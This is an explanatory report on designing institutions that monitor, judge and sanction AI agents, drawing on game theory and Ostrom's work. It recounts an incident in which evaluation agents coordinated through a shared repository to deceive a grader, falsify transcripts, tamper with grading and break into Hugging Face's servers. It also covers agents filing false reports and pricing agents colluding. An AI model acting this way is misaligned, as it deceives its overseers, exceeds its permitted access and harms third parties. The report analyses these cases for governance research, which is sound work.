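# Governing the institutions that enforce rules on AI systems

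## What an enforcement institution for AI agents is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with little human intervention. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Operators increasingly use agents in settings where they interact with other operators' agents. For example, marketing agents compete for attention on social media, and personal agents interact on behalf of their users on the platform MoltBook. In these settings, what benefits one agent can harm everyone else, and training each agent well may not be enough to prevent that.

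An enforcement institution for AI systems is a standing arrangement of rules and roles for detecting when those systems break rules, judging the breaches and imposing consequences. Courts and fisheries inspectorates do this for people and firms. The enforcer is whoever carries out any of these tasks. For AI systems, it could be a public agency, a company that runs a platform, or another program.

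### Two agents and an agreement

Suppose two firms each run an AI agent that draws data from the same public weather service. Too many requests slow the service down, so the firms agree to cap their requests, which also keeps the service usable for everyone else. Each agent can keep the agreement or break it. The table shows each firm's daily earnings in dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B's agent keeps the agreement | B's agent breaks it |
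|---|---|---|
| A's agent keeps the agreement | 300, 300 | 100, 400 |
| A's agent breaks it | 400, 100 | 200, 200 |

An agent that breaks the agreement always earns its firm 100 more. If the other agent keeps the agreement, the breaker's firm earns 400 instead of 300; if the other agent breaks it too, the firm earns 200 instead of 100. Each breach also costs the other firm 200, so the firms' combined earnings fall from 600 to 500 with one breach and to 400 with two. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma.

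The table also shows the outcome to expect if each agent serves only its own firm's earnings. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its firm's earnings from 300 to 400 by breaking the agreement. A single breach is not one either, because the agent still complying can raise its firm's earnings from 100 to 200 by breaking the agreement too. Mutual breach is an equilibrium, because an agent that returned to compliance alone would reduce its firm's earnings from 200 to 100. It is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both firms with 200, although both would prefer 300.

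Signing the agreement left the payoffs unchanged, but a penalty changes them. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) works through the same dilemma with payoffs in years of jail, where defecting always saves a player one year. It then adds a penalty that grows with the number of times a player has defected. Once the penalty exceeds one year, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the table above, the gain from a breach is 100. If every breach carried a penalty of 150, a lone breaker would net 250 instead of the 300 it would get by complying, and an agent that answered a breach with a breach would net 50 instead of 100. Real enforcers miss some breaches, so the deterrence condition compares the gain from a breach with the *expected* sanction.

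The two agents might manage without an outsider if they deal with each other repeatedly. Harré discusses tit-for-tat, a strategy in which each player repeats the other's previous move, so a breach by one brings a breach by the other in the next round. It needs no central body and very little memory, though the players themselves bear the losses from retaliating. But each player must be able to recognise the other when they next meet. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure AI agents, which weakens the persistent identities and reputations that human arrangements often rely on.

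The table describes incentives, but AI agents may not act on them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) notes that the classical theory of such games assumes players rationally maximise their own payoff, and that language models often don't.

### Monitoring, adjudication and sanctions

An enforcer has three functions. Monitoring is finding out what the agents do, which in the example requires counting requests. Adjudication is deciding whether a breach occurred and who is responsible, since a spike in the count might come from a faulty counter. Sanctioning is imposing a penalty for the breach, such as a fine, a loss of access or exclusion. One body may perform all three functions, or several may divide them.

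The same trio appears in the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, who studied how fishers, irrigators and forest users govern the resources they share. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) lists monitoring, sanctioning and dispute resolution as especially important to any form of governance in which some participants will take whatever advantage they can. It also distinguishes norms from rules. A norm specifies what certain actors may, must or must not do under certain conditions. A rule adds an "or else" by giving someone the job of punishing those who fail to comply. By this definition, the request cap is only a norm until the firms name an enforcer.

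Adjudication is the function that designers are most tempted to skip, because it is slow and requires judgment. Ye and Steinhardt tested what happens without it. They simulated three settings (product marketing, competing chatbots, and fishing fleets that share a lake) in which half the agents were well behaved and half were not. In one version, the bad agents were language models further trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the three settings. Any agent could report any other, and a single report immediately removed its target and ended the target's rewards. The badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. It worked better in the fishing setting, where the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably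 because a rival that overfishes also harms the agent that reports it. Accusations are easy to make, so how far an enforcer can trust one depends on what the accuser stands to gain.

### Three levels of rules

The cap on requests is a rule, and so is the procedure for changing it. Ostrom's framework sorts rules into three levels by what they govern.

Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct. In the example, they set the cap and the fine for exceeding it. Collective-choice rules govern how the participants make and change operational rules. For example, a committee of the two firms might review the cap every quarter and appoint the monitor. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in those decisions and by what procedure, such as whether the committee needs unanimity or whether the farmers and sailors who also use the weather service get a seat on it.

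The levels are nested, and each draws its authority from the one above. McGinnis notes that participants who feel badly represented at one level may try to move the question to another. For example, a firm that cannot get its cap raised may find it easier to change who votes on caps.

Törnberg applies the scheme to populations of AI agents. In his account, people must keep authority over the purposes such a population serves and the risks it may take, and must be accountable to those affected. Within those limits, the agents can work without asking a human to approve every decision.

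### Who pays for punishment

Enforcement creates a second dilemma. Suppose a breach costs ten other users of the weather service 20 each, and catching and cutting off the breaker costs 50. Together, the ten would recover 200 by spending 50, but any one of them acting alone would spend 50 to recover 20. Each would rather leave enforcement to another, so the breach goes unpunished.

Economists use the term second-order free-riders for people who follow the rules but leave punishment to others. Fining them as well leads to an endless regress, because someone has to pay to impose each new fine, and others can again leave that to them. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) also point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* that when everyone complies, there is nobody to punish, so people who are willing to punish behave the same as people who aren't. The unwilling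 can then increase in number unnoticed until someone breaks the rules and goes unpunished.

Sigmund and colleagues propose collecting the money for sanctions in advance. They compare peer punishment, in which individuals fine offenders afterwards at their own expense, with pool punishment, in which participants pay into a fund for sanctions before anyone knows whether there will be offenders. Anyone who doesn't pay into the fund is visible at once, even in a year when nobody breaks the rules. They modelled a population whose members copy whatever strategy earns the most. When the fund fined only those who broke the main rule, its supporters made up one seventh of the population in the long run, and there was little cooperation. When it also fined those who had not paid in, its supporters came to make up the whole population. Both results depend on members being free to stay out of the joint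 venture and receive a modest fixed income instead. When participation was compulsory, everyone in the model ended up free-riding.

People behave roughly as the model predicts. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), groups of five played a game in which each player could put 50 cents into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. Players could pay for a "police" before seeing who had contributed, or pay to fine individuals afterwards. In the eight groups that had both options, when players who didn't pay for the police were also fined, a majority chose the police in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment fell almost to zero.

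The stable arrangement was less efficient. In a separate set of groups, where the police was the only form of punishment available, extending the fines to non-payers cut average earnings by about a third. That figure is a poor guide to what enforcement must cost in general, because Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to see whether people would choose stability over efficiency, which they did. Still, somebody has to pay an enforcer in quiet years as well as busy ones, and the payments have to be hard to avoid.

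An enforcement institution for AI agents is a form of pool punishment, so it has the same problem. Researchers have already built this dilemma into games for language models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), each model chooses every round between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't, and members of the first group give up some of their own payoff whenever they punish another member.

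### Cooperation that deserves a sanction

An enforcer needs a stricter standard of cooperation than game theorists, who would call the top-left cell of the table cooperation whatever the agreement was about. If the request cap were replaced by an agreement between two selling agents to keep prices high, the numbers could stay the same: 300 for each firm at the high price, 400 for a firm whose agent alone undercuts, and 200 each if both compete. But the customers, who aren't in the table, would be better off in the bottom-right cell, and an enforcer that punished breaches would be working for a cartel.

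Cooperation is therefore worth protecting when agents follow rules that serve the people those rules affect. Agents that cooperate to fix prices warrant sanctions. Ye and Steinhardt cite earlier work in which competing pricing agents converged on prices high enough to harm consumers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the logic of competition law to AI agents, which is to impose penalties greater than the benefits of colluding. In the table, each firm earns 100 more from the cartel than from competition, so the sanction has to exceed 100.

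Agents can also cooperate harmfully without any market. Törnberg opens with an incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain information about the evaluation. The agents worked together well, so an enforcer that measured only cooperation would have rated them highly.

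### Agents, operators and developers

A sanction can fall on the agent itself or on people, either the operator or the developer that trained the underlying model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes three kinds of sanction on the agent: lowering its reward or score, restricting its capabilities, and excluding it from the setting.

The difference matters because the extra 100 in the table goes to a firm. Shutting out the firm's agent stops that agent from doing further damage, but the sanction barely affects the firm if it can start an identical copy a minute later under a new name. An enforcer also cannot count on the agent to learn from the sanction. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which sets out a protocol for knowledge bases that many AI agents write together, notes that some agents are stateless, meaning they carry no memory from one session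 to the next. It concludes that sanctions on agents cannot rely on deterrence alone and must include technical limits on what the agent can do. For more severe sanctions, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

Several other proposals also place the consequences on a person or a company. Törnberg would hold identifiable operators accountable, using records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes an adjudication layer that automatically enforces agreed consequences on an agent's human owners. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that, once someone has verified a breach, each party dealing with the agent limits what it will let the agent do, in proportion to the breach, and restores the agent's standing after a remedy. The effect counts against the legal person behind the agent. The paper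 treats it as unknown whether signs of disapproval from other agents might also change an agent's conduct directly.

Sometimes the developer is a better target for enforcement than the operator. The badly trained agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations broke rules they had been instructed to follow, because of their training. When many operators run agents on the same model, all of those agents may have the same fault. Fining each operator would not fix it, and the developer is better placed to do so. An enforcer therefore needs a way to tell whether a bad instruction or a bad model caused a violation, which depends largely on what records it can obtain.

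### The questions that follow

All of this assumes that an outside body is needed, so the first question is which safety properties individual systems cannot secure by themselves. If there are any, the second question is how a sanctioning structure would work in detail. Some proposals would publish an agent's possible standings and the moves between them as a machine-readable "governance graph". The third question, an empirical one, is whether AI agents respond to sanctions at all.

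An enforcement institution can be well designed and still be controlled by the wrong people. Who writes the rules, and who may change them? What gives the enforcer the right to rule, and why would those concerned accept it? How might it be captured, so that it serves those it should restrain? Who oversees the enforcer, and how can it be protected from attack and political override? Several bodies already impose consequences for AI behaviour in 2026. We can compare their practice against these questions, then ask how much of the case for such institutions the evidence supports.

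## Which safety properties individual systems cannot secure

Training one agent well can remove that agent's faults, but some safety failures don't come from a fault in any one agent. A safety property belongs to a single AI system if some redesign of that system would secure it while the design of every other system stays fixed. Otherwise, it belongs to the policy layer, meaning the rules and institutions that bind many AI systems at once.

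In the example of the two firms that agreed to cap their requests to a weather service, firm A can secure its own compliance by rebuilding its agent to always keep the agreement. This doesn't secure mutual compliance, because firm B still earns more if its agent breaks the agreement. Firm A could instead build an agent that plays tit-for-tat, and B's agent might then comply to avoid retaliation, but only if it considers future consequences. Tit-for-tat also works badly when 50 agents share the service, because an agent that retaliates by flooding the service also punishes the 48 others that did nothing wrong.

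A property can belong to the policy layer without needing a regulator. The weather service could set a fixed limit on the number of requests it answers from each agent, and that rule would also bind many systems at once.

### Restraint that rivals can exploit

Sometimes incentives are the obstacle, because a party that restrains itself is worse off and its rivals benefit. A recent example involves an AI developer rather than AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

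The test applies to developers as well as agents. Anthropic could pause its own development, but it couldn't secure an industry in which nobody builds models faster than the safeguards for them are developed, because its competitors could carry on. The effect of a pause therefore also depends on a company's lead. A company that is far ahead can stop for a few months and still be ahead, while one level with its rivals would lose its position and the world would gain little safety.

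One company's decision is limited evidence. A developer that wanted to keep building for commercial reasons could offer the same justification, and the change of policy doesn't prove that keeping the pledge was impossible. Developers also restrain themselves without waiting for others when they have little enough to lose. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI stopped training and running a research model that had led a cyberattack, along with the models derived from it. OpenAI had never intended to release that model, so it probably lost much less by stopping than it would have in a general pause.

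### Patterns that no single system sees

Suppose a weather service can answer 1,000 requests a minute, and fifty agents each send 25. The total is 1,250, so the service slows down for everyone. Each agent accounts for only 2 per cent of the traffic, and if one stopped, the total would still be 1,225. This can happen even if no operator has a bad motive. Every operator might gladly cut its agent to 20 requests a minute, which would solve the problem, but an agent that sees only its own traffic can't know that 20 is the right number.

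Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people could always submit hundreds of comments, applications or filings to public offices, but the work involved kept the numbers down. AI can reduce that work enough for submissions to overwhelm offices built for human volumes. An agent that helps one resident object to one building project has done nothing wrong, and if it refused, the office would still receive almost as many submissions.

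Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Großmann imagines a small hacking group that doesn't know the software its target runs on. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each answer is permissible, but together they may make the attack feasible. If the group puts all its questions to one system that keeps a record, that system could in principle detect the pattern. If the group spreads its questions across three companies' systems, none of them has the whole pattern, and if one refuses to answer, the group can take its question to a fourth.

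Refusing more often also means helping benign users less. Großmann cites a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues (2026) in which an AI system cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, so any advice that fully helps the benign users helps the malicious ones as well.

### Claims that someone has to decide between

More information would not settle every case. Suppose a storm is coming, and harbour masters and farmers each need 800 requests a minute from a service that can answer 1,000. Their agents report these needs honestly, but someone still has to decide how much each group gets. If the farmers' agents always give way, the conflict disappears, but only because whoever designed those agents has decided for the farmers. One agent can't supply both the authority to make this decision and the power to bind the losing side to it.

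Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, faces the same difficulty. Großmann argues that human values don't define a single target, because they differ between people, conflict with each other and change over time. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. A process that is fair to people who disagree also needs their participation and some way to hold them to the result, and an engineer can't build either of those into a model.

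### What belongs to the individual system

Many safety properties, including honesty and competence, depend on the individual system. A developer can change whether its agent tells the truth regardless of what other agents do. If an agent misreads its own request counter, fining the operator may prompt a repair, but the repair is still a change to the agent. Staying within the limits of a task and keeping a user's data private also depend on the individual system.

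Some harms that spread through society could still be addressed by changing a single system. Großmann describes work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on software that sends police to areas where records show the most crime. When more police are in an area, they observe more crime there, and the new records lead the software to send police there again. This feedback loop can escalate even when the police accurately record crime wherever they go. But it involves only one system, and the designers could change how that system learns from its own effects.

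Properties that belong to one system can still be very hard to secure. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that, for sufficiently general systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system has a given alignment property. This is a worst-case result, and narrower systems can be easier to check. Small failure rates also add up, since a model that fails once in a million tasks will fail ten times a day on average if it handles ten million tasks daily.

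Developers can observe some properties of an individual agent only when it is in a group. For example, an agent may refuse an improper request from a user but accept the same request from another agent. Whether it refuses such requests from other agents is a property of that agent, but its developer has to test it with them to find out.

### Whether alignment composes

Großmann argues more broadly that alignment does not compose: a group of aligned systems need not be aligned. If each model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that guarantee has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs a separate guarantee, the individual guarantees have not carried over. On this view, the same problem recurs when groups of agents deal with people and institutions, so alignment at one level never guarantees alignment at the next.

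The closest evidence comes from *AI organizations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen et al., 2026), which compared single agents with organisations of several agents. The models used had been trained to follow Claude's constitution, a document that sets out ethical principles. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but followed the principles less well.

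Großmann draws on three other studies from 2026. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared objective and didn't tell them to collude. Agents that could talk privately sometimes pursued conflicting goals, and the group performed worse, although agents that talked about colluding didn't always do it. De Marzo and colleagues studied how opinions spread among agents and found that conformity can push a population towards the opposite of its members' default position. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decisions, even when the models and prompts stayed the same.

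These results don't support the claim equally well. De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned when it follows its own default position, so an agent that changed its mind for a good reason would count as misaligned. The effect of speaking order makes a group's decisions hard to predict from its members, but not necessarily harmful. Großmann also concedes that none of the studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The organisations that Shen and colleagues tested may have brought out faults that the models already had.

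Part of the argument needs no experiment, because it depends on whose interests an "aligned" agent serves. In the weather-service table, each agent can serve its own firm perfectly, and both firms still end up with 200 instead of 300. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes collusion among AI agents in these terms, and members of the same group have tested it in a simulated market. Each agent pursues its assigned goal, so an audit of one agent would miss the problem. If "aligned" instead means serving everyone affected, aligned agents would keep the agreement and the incentive problem would go away. But the fifty agents would still overload the service, and the harbour masters and farmers would still need a decision.

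*Multi-agent risks from advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks from interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they get in each other's way despite having compatible goals. They come into conflict when their goals clash, and they collude when they cooperate at the expense of others.

Preventing collusion doesn't always require the policy layer. When two selling agents fix prices, rebuilding one so that it always competes would protect customers, because its rival could then do no better than to compete too. But the firm running that agent would earn 200 instead of 300, so it has little reason to rebuild it. In a larger group of colluding agents, one agent's refusal to collude may have no effect.

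Groups of agents may also become more capable than any of their members. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose an agenda called "distributional AGI safety", which Pierucci and colleagues take as their starting point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a single model that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Tomašev and colleagues instead consider a "patchwork", in which general capability arises from many specialised agents that communicate, delegate tasks and trade through shared infrastructure. Aligning one model would not make such a patchwork safe. If something went wrong, so many agents might have contributed that nobody could say who was responsible. They call for benchmarks, test environments and governance standards for whole systems of agents. How urgent this work is depends partly on whether AGI arrives in this form.

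### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together in roughly this way. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents weren't fully isolated, because they installed software through Artifactory, a shared repository that didn't keep its users' activity separate. Many of the tasks were also probably impossible, since OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

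Agents had started leaving messages in Artifactory two months earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a training run on 12 May in which an agent left a note asking others to upload a file it needed but couldn't reach. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. By early July agents had taken administrator control of the repository, and the volume of their activity had knocked it offline. OpenAI replaced it and restarted the tests on 7 July.

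The fullest account of the following week is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create directories in the new repository and that other agents could read the directory names. It used one to ask for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages.

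The agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. As far as METR could tell, they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They therefore spent most of their effort trying to deceive a grader that OpenAI wasn't running. One agent with a large budget coordinated hundreds of others, which tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify transcripts and tamper with the grading.

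The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated files. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join. By the afternoon they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, mostly looking for clues about the grader. According to OpenAI, they also downloaded four private code repositories.

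Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on the 19th and connected it to the attack a day later.

### Faulty agents or a dangerous group?

METR treats the attack as a misalignment incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability. Their logged reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them took part. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for copying hidden answers and for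 probing systems outside their task, and both habits became more common as training went on.

The incident therefore can't show that well-aligned agents form dangerous groups, because agents that reliably stayed within their tasks would not have attacked anyone. Changes outside the individual agent also helped. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and supporting software of its public product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

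METR judges that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. For example, an agent shuts down once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the grader at work. Agents that were about to finish left behind scripts that would post to the board when the grader ran, and one script revealed the start of the command that launched the grader. The agents that did this gained nothing and risked failing their own tasks. In similar experiments, other agents pressed reluctant ones to go ahead for the good of the group.

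METR reports that the agents, despite cooperating, never found a general way past the grader during the period it studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was wrong or deliberately misleading.

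Whether the incident passes the test depends on what counts as one system. If OpenAI had rebuilt only one of the roughly 1,200 agents, the attack would very likely still have happened. Even the agent that founded the main message board was probably replaceable, since other agents had set up a different board five hours earlier. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so rebuilding that model would have changed nearly all of them. The incident is good evidence that no single agent could secure the group's good behaviour by behaving well itself. It is weaker evidence that an outside institution is needed, because OpenAI ran all the agents and had the authority to stop them.

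A single agent might have stopped the attack by telling a person about it. The technology newsletter Platformer noted that METR's search found only three to six examples of agents that briefly considered alerting humans. An agent's willingness to report would not have been enough, because someone also had to check the alert and act on it. OpenAI had already missed one chance to act on a warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

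### Whether common training is enough

A sceptic could use the same 95 per cent figure to argue against a separate policy layer. If a few developers train the models behind most agents, each developer's training already works as a common policy for many agents. A correction to a model can reach every agent that runs on it, and a developer can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did after the attack.

Models that share training can share mistakes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misalignment that emerges during a task may be correlated across copies of a model. OpenAI believes common training was part of the cause in the Hugging Face case. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this training generalised, so that agents with separate tasks also learned to contact each other through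 improvised channels. Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other. Törnberg points out that agents that share a model may share its errors, so their agreement provides little independent evidence.

Each company also trains only its own agents. A developer whose agents hold back while its rivals' agents don't is in the same position as a firm that keeps the request cap alone, and it has the same incentive problem that Anthropic faced with its pledge. Even a developer that trained every agent in the world would have no obvious right to decide between the harbour masters and the farmers.

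### Agents that follow laws and norms

Developers could also try to build agents that obey the law and social norms of their own accord. This would help most with incentives, because nobody would have to catch offenders if every agent reliably obeyed a legal limit on requests. Somebody would still have to set the limit at 20, revise it when more agents arrived, and deal with agents whose developers hadn't built them to obey it. Laws also differ between countries, and Großmann notes that a system that is legal in one country and illegal in another can still have effects across the border.

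Norms are harder to build into an agent, because agents develop their own. On the message board, agents adopted conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared work. When one agent hesitated over an experiment that would probably end its chances of passing, others told it to honour its commitment, and it cited fairness in its logged reasoning as a reason to go ahead. An agent trained to follow the norms around it might have fitted in well. But its developer would have to specify whose norms count, which is again a question of authority.

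### What an institution needs from the agents

Institutions depend on individual systems too. An enforcer can do little about an agent it can't identify. The agents on the message board chose their own names, and some later used cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys for this purpose and 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but it didn't link the name to anything outside the board. To make that link, an enforcer would need the operator's records of which agents it started.

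The agents must also respond to sanctions in the way the enforcer intends. The ExploitGym agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail them for breaking the rules, and many reacted by looking for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in doing this. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes METR saw were small. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

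The threat also failed the deterrence condition. An agent caught cheating would fail its task, but an agent that followed the rules on an impossible task would fail too. Since being caught was no worse than complying, the threat gave the agent a reason to hide its cheating but no reason to follow the rules.

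## How a sanctioning structure works

The ExploitGym agents had to guess what penalty they faced, and guessed wrong, since OpenAI wasn't running the grader they tried to deceive. A sanctioning structure can instead make public in advance what counts as a breach and what the consequences are. Pierucci and colleagues propose a governance graph for this, a public, machine-readable list of the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them. Formally, the graph has a set of standings Q, a set of moves E, and a function δ that maps an agent's current standing and an observed signal to its next standing. For example, δ(Warning, further breach) = Fined.

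### One breach from start to finish

To test the idea, Pierucci and colleagues built a graph for a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. In every round they choose how much of each to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The rules prohibit market division, in which each firm takes one product and largely leaves the other to its rival.

Suppose firm 1 makes 80 units of product A and 5 of product B, and firm 2 does the reverse. Language models in an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) often settled on roughly this split. The quantities, prices and market shares are public, and a program called the Oracle checks them. The Oracle is a detector built from fixed thresholds, with no language model inside it. It looks for four signals:

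- **Synchronised moves:** several firms change their output in the same direction at once.
- **Rigidity:** the firms' quantities stay unusually close together for several rounds.
- **Concentration:** the sum of the squared market shares for one product is high. With two firms, it is 0.5 if they share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. Here firm 1 sells 80 of the 85 units of A, which gives 0.89.
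- **Specialisation:** a firm's output varies a lot between products, relative to its average. With two products, the measure is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a firm that makes only one. For firm 1 it is 0.88.

If the signals cross their thresholds, the Oracle opens a case that cites the rule and the evidence, but it cannot punish the firm. A separate "policy program" uses the case and the firm's current standing to request a move on the graph. The Controller, which carries out sanctions, then checks that the move exists, that the firm has the right standing for it, and that any waiting period is over. During the experiment, 244 requests for suspension failed because the coordination had not lasted long enough.

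The graph, the policy program and all the parameters are in one public file, the manifest. The Controller can make only the moves that the manifest lists, so it cannot suspend a firm for a first offence unless somebody changes the manifest. The market's manifest has five standings.

| Standing | Effect on the firm | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Trades normally | |
| Warning | Public notice, no financial penalty | Expires after a set time |
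| Fined | Loses 35, 75 or 100 per cent of each round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained good conduct, or a credit |
| Credited | Brief period of rehabilitation | Follows automatically |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

The Controller records each move, including those it refuses, in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry includes the case, the timing and the version of the manifest in force. The log's value as evidence depends on who keeps it.

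Before each round, both firms receive a notice of their standing. In one run, a firm's notice for round 25 listed a penalty rate of 100 per cent, total penalties of $3,028.20, and two clean rounds still needed for relief. The institution changes only what a firm earns from the quantities it chooses, unless it suspends the firm, which forces the firm's output to zero.

A fined firm has to diversify to recover. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earn it a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. But it gets no relief until concentration falls to 0.65 or below, which in a two-firm market means a split of about 77 to 23.

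Adjudication is the weakest part of this design. The Oracle's finding is only a "probable violation", but the process gives a firm no chance to offer an innocent explanation before the Controller acts.

A simpler graph with only two standings, active and suspended, has about three parameters to set, compared with at least eighteen for a four-step ladder that lets agents regain their standing. But the simpler graph treats a minor pricing anomaly like systematic manipulation. Pierucci and colleagues warn that this may deter cautious agents from legitimate competition, while aggressive ones accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. Harré points out that monitoring, sanctioning and updating rules all use resources, so a more elaborate scheme can be worse overall even if it produces more cooperation.

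### The missing "or else"

Someone has to break a rule like "firms must compete fairly" into parts before a program can apply it. Pierucci and colleagues do this with a method from the study of human institutions. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Crawford and Ostrom sorted institutional statements into shared strategies, norms and rules, according to which components they contain. The version used for the graph has six components.

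| Component | Weather service | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any agent that uses the service | Any firm in the market |
| Must, may or must not | Must not | Must |
| Does what | Send more than 20 | Choose independently |
| To what | Requests | Its quantity of each product |
| When | In any one minute | Tested when the Oracle finds evidence of collusion |
| Or else | Loses access for a day | Moves from Active to Warning |

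A shared strategy is something agents do because it suits them, such as sending their requests at night. A norm adds a "must", and a rule, in McGinnis's account, also adds an "or else", which is a penalty for not complying.

On this definition, an instruction in a prompt is only a norm, and adding a threat doesn't change that unless somebody carries it out. In one version of the market experiment, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division and included a warning that the firms' decisions "may be monitored". No program or person was responsible for acting on a breach, and the prompt did little to reduce collusion.

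Training is a less clear-cut case, because developers reward some outputs and penalise others, but these consequences stop when training ends. After that, the agent follows a norm only as far as training has disposed it to, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that a capable agent may override a norm that interferes with a goal.

People often follow norms that nobody enforces, out of guilt or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues assume that AI systems lack reliable equivalents, so their graph relies on formal sanctions alone. This may underrate training, since a well-trained agent might follow a norm even against its own interests. Sanctions may also be less effective than the design assumes, because they influence only agents that take consequences into account. Ye and Steinhardt noted that language models often don't maximise their own payoff.

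The two approaches can be combined. The same group suggests training agents on records of behaviour under a working institution. This training would again produce a norm, and the rule would still be needed for agents that other developers had trained differently.

### When compliance pays

For an agent that does weigh consequences, we can calculate how large a sanction has to be. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the probability that the enforcer detects it, and S the sanction. An agent that breaks the rule gains G and expects to lose pS, so compliance pays when

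pS ≥ G.

In the weather example, G is 100. If the enforcer catches one breach in four, p is 0.25 and S must be at least 400. (At exactly 400, the agent does equally well either way.)

Pierucci and colleagues define S as everything a firm expects to lose once a case escalates, including later fines and suspensions, with losses further in the future counting for less. Counting later losses matters because a fine on one day's profit can't exceed that profit. A firm whose agent is the only one to break the agreement earns 400 that day, so even a fine of the whole amount only just meets the condition. Any larger sanction has to take earnings from other days.

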